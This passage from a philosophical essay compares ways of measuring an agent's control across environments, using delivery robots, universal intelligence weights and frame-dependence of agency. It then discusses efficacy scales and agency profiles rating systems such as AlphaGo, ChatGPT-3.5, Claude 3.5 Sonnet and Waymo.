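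Barack and Jaegle also consider how much has to change before an agent is in a new context. Otto's circumstances differ slightly between morning and evening, and if every difference created a new context, we could never compare him with himself. They liken a context to a line with the equation y = mx + b. Changing x moves us to another point on the same line, while changing m or b gives a different line. But they don't say which changes in circumstances stay within a context and which create a new one. Anyone who compares control across environments also has to decide which changes create a new environment, for instance whether a town in the rain is a separate environment from the same town in sunshine.

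### Two couriers and four measures

Suppose a firm has two delivery robots, P on wheels and Q on legs. The firm has already chosen a way to add up outcomes within each environment, so it can score a robot's overall control there from 0 to 1:

| | Town | Farmland | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simplest measure is an agent's score in its *actual environment*. P scores higher than Q in town and lower everywhere else. A duplicate of P in the hills has only a third of the control that P has in town. If a difference that large counts as "much", COMPARABILITY is false. Duplicates of Q satisfy it, because they have the same control in all three places, but it has to hold for every agent.

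A *weighted average* is more useful to a firm that hasn't yet decided where to send its robots. If it makes 60 per cent of its deliveries in town and 20 per cent in each of the other places, P's average is:

(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.66

Q's average is 0.5 whatever the weights are. P leads when town has more than a third of the total weight. P and Q tie if all three places have equal weight, and Q leads if town has a weight of 0.2 and the others have 0.4 each.

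Like the two marathon runners, exact duplicates score equally when we assess them over the same situations, so COMPARABILITY is trivially true of their averages. But P's average of 0.66 is of little use to a customer in the hills who is waiting for P to bring her medicine.

A cautious buyer may judge each robot by its *worst case*. P's lowest score is 0.3 and Q's is 0.5, so Q ranks higher. This result depends on which environments the buyer considers. If she includes every possible one, both robots score zero, since either could end up sealed in concrete. COMPARABILITY would then be true of all agents, but only because they would all get the same score.

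*Worst regret* accounts for how hard each environment is. An agent's regret in an environment is the best score any compared agent gets there, minus its own. If we compare only P and Q, the best scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. P's largest regret is 0.2, in the farmland or the hills, while Q's is 0.4, in town. A smaller regret is better, so P is ahead.

But suppose the firm also considers R, a robot on tracks that scores 0.95 in the farmland and zero elsewhere. P's largest regret rises to 0.65 and Q's to 0.45, so Q now ranks above P, although neither P nor Q has changed.

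| Measure | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | P |
| Average, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| Average, weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Q |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.50 | Q |
| Worst regret, P and Q only | 0.20 | 0.40 | P |
| Worst regret, with R | 0.65 | 0.45 | Q |

Regret measures how well an agent uses what its environment offers, so two agents can have equal regret even when one has more control over its environment. Among agents that have only one button, the agent at the dead button has no regret, because none of the others could do better there. Its duplicate, which can light a lamp with its button, also has no regret.

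Finally, the firm could keep the scores separate, as a *profile*. It would then say that P is better in town and Q is better elsewhere, without ranking them overall. Duplicates share the whole profile and differ only in which entry currently applies to them. COMPARABILITY therefore implies that no agent's profile has entries that are far apart. Q's entries are all the same, but P's differ by 0.6.

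### Weighting every possible environment

The courier firm can take its weights from its order book. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), looked for weights that would not depend on any particular purpose. They defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted average of its success across all environments that a computer program could produce:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all such environments μ

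- π is the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.

Simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Barack and Jaegle would add that maximising this average is one particular task, as is maximising the average over any other weighted set of tests.

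All the agents in the formula choose from the same set of actions. If those actions are their basic abilities, agents with the same basic abilities can get very different scores, because one may choose well and another badly. COMPARABILITY then fails if we use this score as a rough measure of control. But if "the same abilities" means that the agents are exact duplicates, they follow the same policy and always get the same score. The same is true of any score that averages over a shared set of environments.

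The weights also depend on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language that runs the programs, because it affects how long each program is. Switching machines changes all program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

Even small changes in program length can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with unrealistically short programs, that one machine needs 1 bit for the town and 3 bits each for the farmland and the hills. The weights are then 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, so P scores about 0.53 and Q about 0.38. If another machine needs 3 bits for the town and 2 bits each for the farmland and the hills, the weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, so P scores about 0.26 and Q about 0.31.

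Jan Leike and Hutter proved a much more general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any policy that a computer could follow, even one that repeats the same action forever, one can choose a reference machine that brings the policy's score as close as one likes to the highest possible score. Conversely, an agent that is optimal under one machine's weights can score close to the minimum under another's.

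The proofs use environments that reward an agent until it departs from a chosen policy, and never again after that. On a machine where such an environment has a very short program, that environment dominates the average, so following the policy looks intelligent.

Researchers have no agreed way of saying which machines are natural, so they have no agreed basis for dismissing these as contrived. The result undermines the hope that simplicity alone can provide weights that suit every purpose. Weighted averages can still be useful when there is a clear reason for the weights, such as the nature of the courier firm's business.

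### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Choosing a reference machine is a decision that someone has to make before measuring anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Schaul and Singh, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't measure agency at all without decisions of this kind. They start from a definition on which an agent must meet four conditions, and they argue that each one requires a choice:

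- *It has a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *It is the source of its actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall doesn't knock itself over when a wrecking ball hits it. Researchers can look for the source with a model of causes and effects, but their answer may depend on which variables they put in the model.
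- *It has goals.* We can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- *It adapts.* A program may respond differently to different inputs but always respond to the same input in the same way. It adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

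The four choices together make up a *reference frame*. Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical and that they have no rigorous definition of a frame or formal proof.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system itself, and therefore not objective. But a relative quantity can still be objective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Kagan and colleagues' own classification also involves one of these choices, since it counts only a change of rule as adaptation.

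The boundary condition supports the argument less strongly than the others do. A person with a stick is a different system from the same person without it, so we would expect the two to be able to do different things. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may seem different in kind, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

Their conclusion is also broader than their evidence. It covers every measurement of agency, but they claim only that the verdict on the source of action depends on the variables in some cases. An agent must meet all four conditions, so a system that fails one of them on every reasonable frame, as a rock probably does, is not an agent on any reasonable frame.

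Some frames are mistaken, such as the one in Tsiokos's test that treats an outside schedule as the agent's own action. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One suggestion they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett is to prefer the frame that best helps us predict or explain what the system does.

The choice of boundary also affects which cases can test COMPARABILITY. Of the two patients who can move only their eyes, one has a screen that follows her gaze. If the screen is part of her environment, the patients have the same basic abilities but very different control, which counts against COMPARABILITY. If we count the screen as part of her, their abilities differ and the case no longer tests the claim. Defenders of COMPARABILITY could remove every counterexample by treating whatever makes the difference as part of the agent, but the claim would then not help us predict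 what happens when someone takes the screen away.

### Efficacy scales and agency profiles

Some measures deliberately include the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a scale of *efficacy* that combines how much control an AI system has within its environment with how much that environment matters to people. In a *mediated* environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people, for example by advising them.

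| Control within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, moving one row down adds as much as moving one column to the right. This choice of weights has some strange results. A robot vacuum cleaner has minor control in a physical environment, so its efficacy is 3, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, an older chatbot that advised millions of people, only a 2. They present the scale as a rough guide and suggest that it may need different weights and more dimensions, such as the scale and speed of a system's effects.

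Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring control within an environment by empowerment, which they describe as a number between 0 and 1. Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, so their measure would need rescaling. Dividing an agent's empowerment by the maximum its set of actions allows would give a number between 0 and 1. But an agent that can only switch a lamp on or off would then score 1, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would class as comprehensive control.

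On their scale, exact duplicates can be far apart. If we count only effects beyond the button, the agent at the dead button has an efficacy of 0. Its duplicate at the lamp plausibly has a 3, for minor control of a physical environment, and its duplicate at the dam a 4, since a flood does substantial and lasting damage. These gaps are weaker evidence against COMPARABILITY than they seem, because the levels only put cases in order. Taken literally, they would make the step from nothing to a lamp three times as large as the step from a lamp to a flooded valley, which is implausible.

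Dung also uses the word "efficacy", but he orders some systems the other way round because he asks whether a system needs a person to act for it. He ranks a language model that only produces text below a program that plays a video game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because advice can change what people do in the real world and a move in a simulated game can't. Both scales are reasonable for their purposes, since Dung's measures how far a system depends on help and theirs is closer to measuring how much harm it might do.

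Efficacy is only one part of a larger profile in both accounts. Dung doesn't add up his five dimensions of agency. System A has more agency than system B, without qualification, only if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on some dimension, we can only compare them one dimension at a time.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions and rate four systems on them. Besides AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, these are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could use software tools, and Waymo's self-driving car:

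| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Applying Dung's rule to these figures settles three of the six possible comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank Waymo against either language model, because Waymo is more autonomous but less general. Adding up each row would put Waymo first with 14 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet second with 13, but this assumes that a point of autonomy is worth as much as a point of generality.

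Exact duplicates are easier to rank this way than different systems. If two copies of a program run in different surroundings and their profiles differ only in efficacy, the copy with more efficacy has more agency under Dung's rule. In practice, new surroundings may change several dimensions at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that giving a model access to outside knowledge can also increase the complexity of the goals it can pursue. If all the changes go in the same direction, the rule still ranks the copies, but it doesn't measure the gap between them, so it can't test COMPARABILITY.
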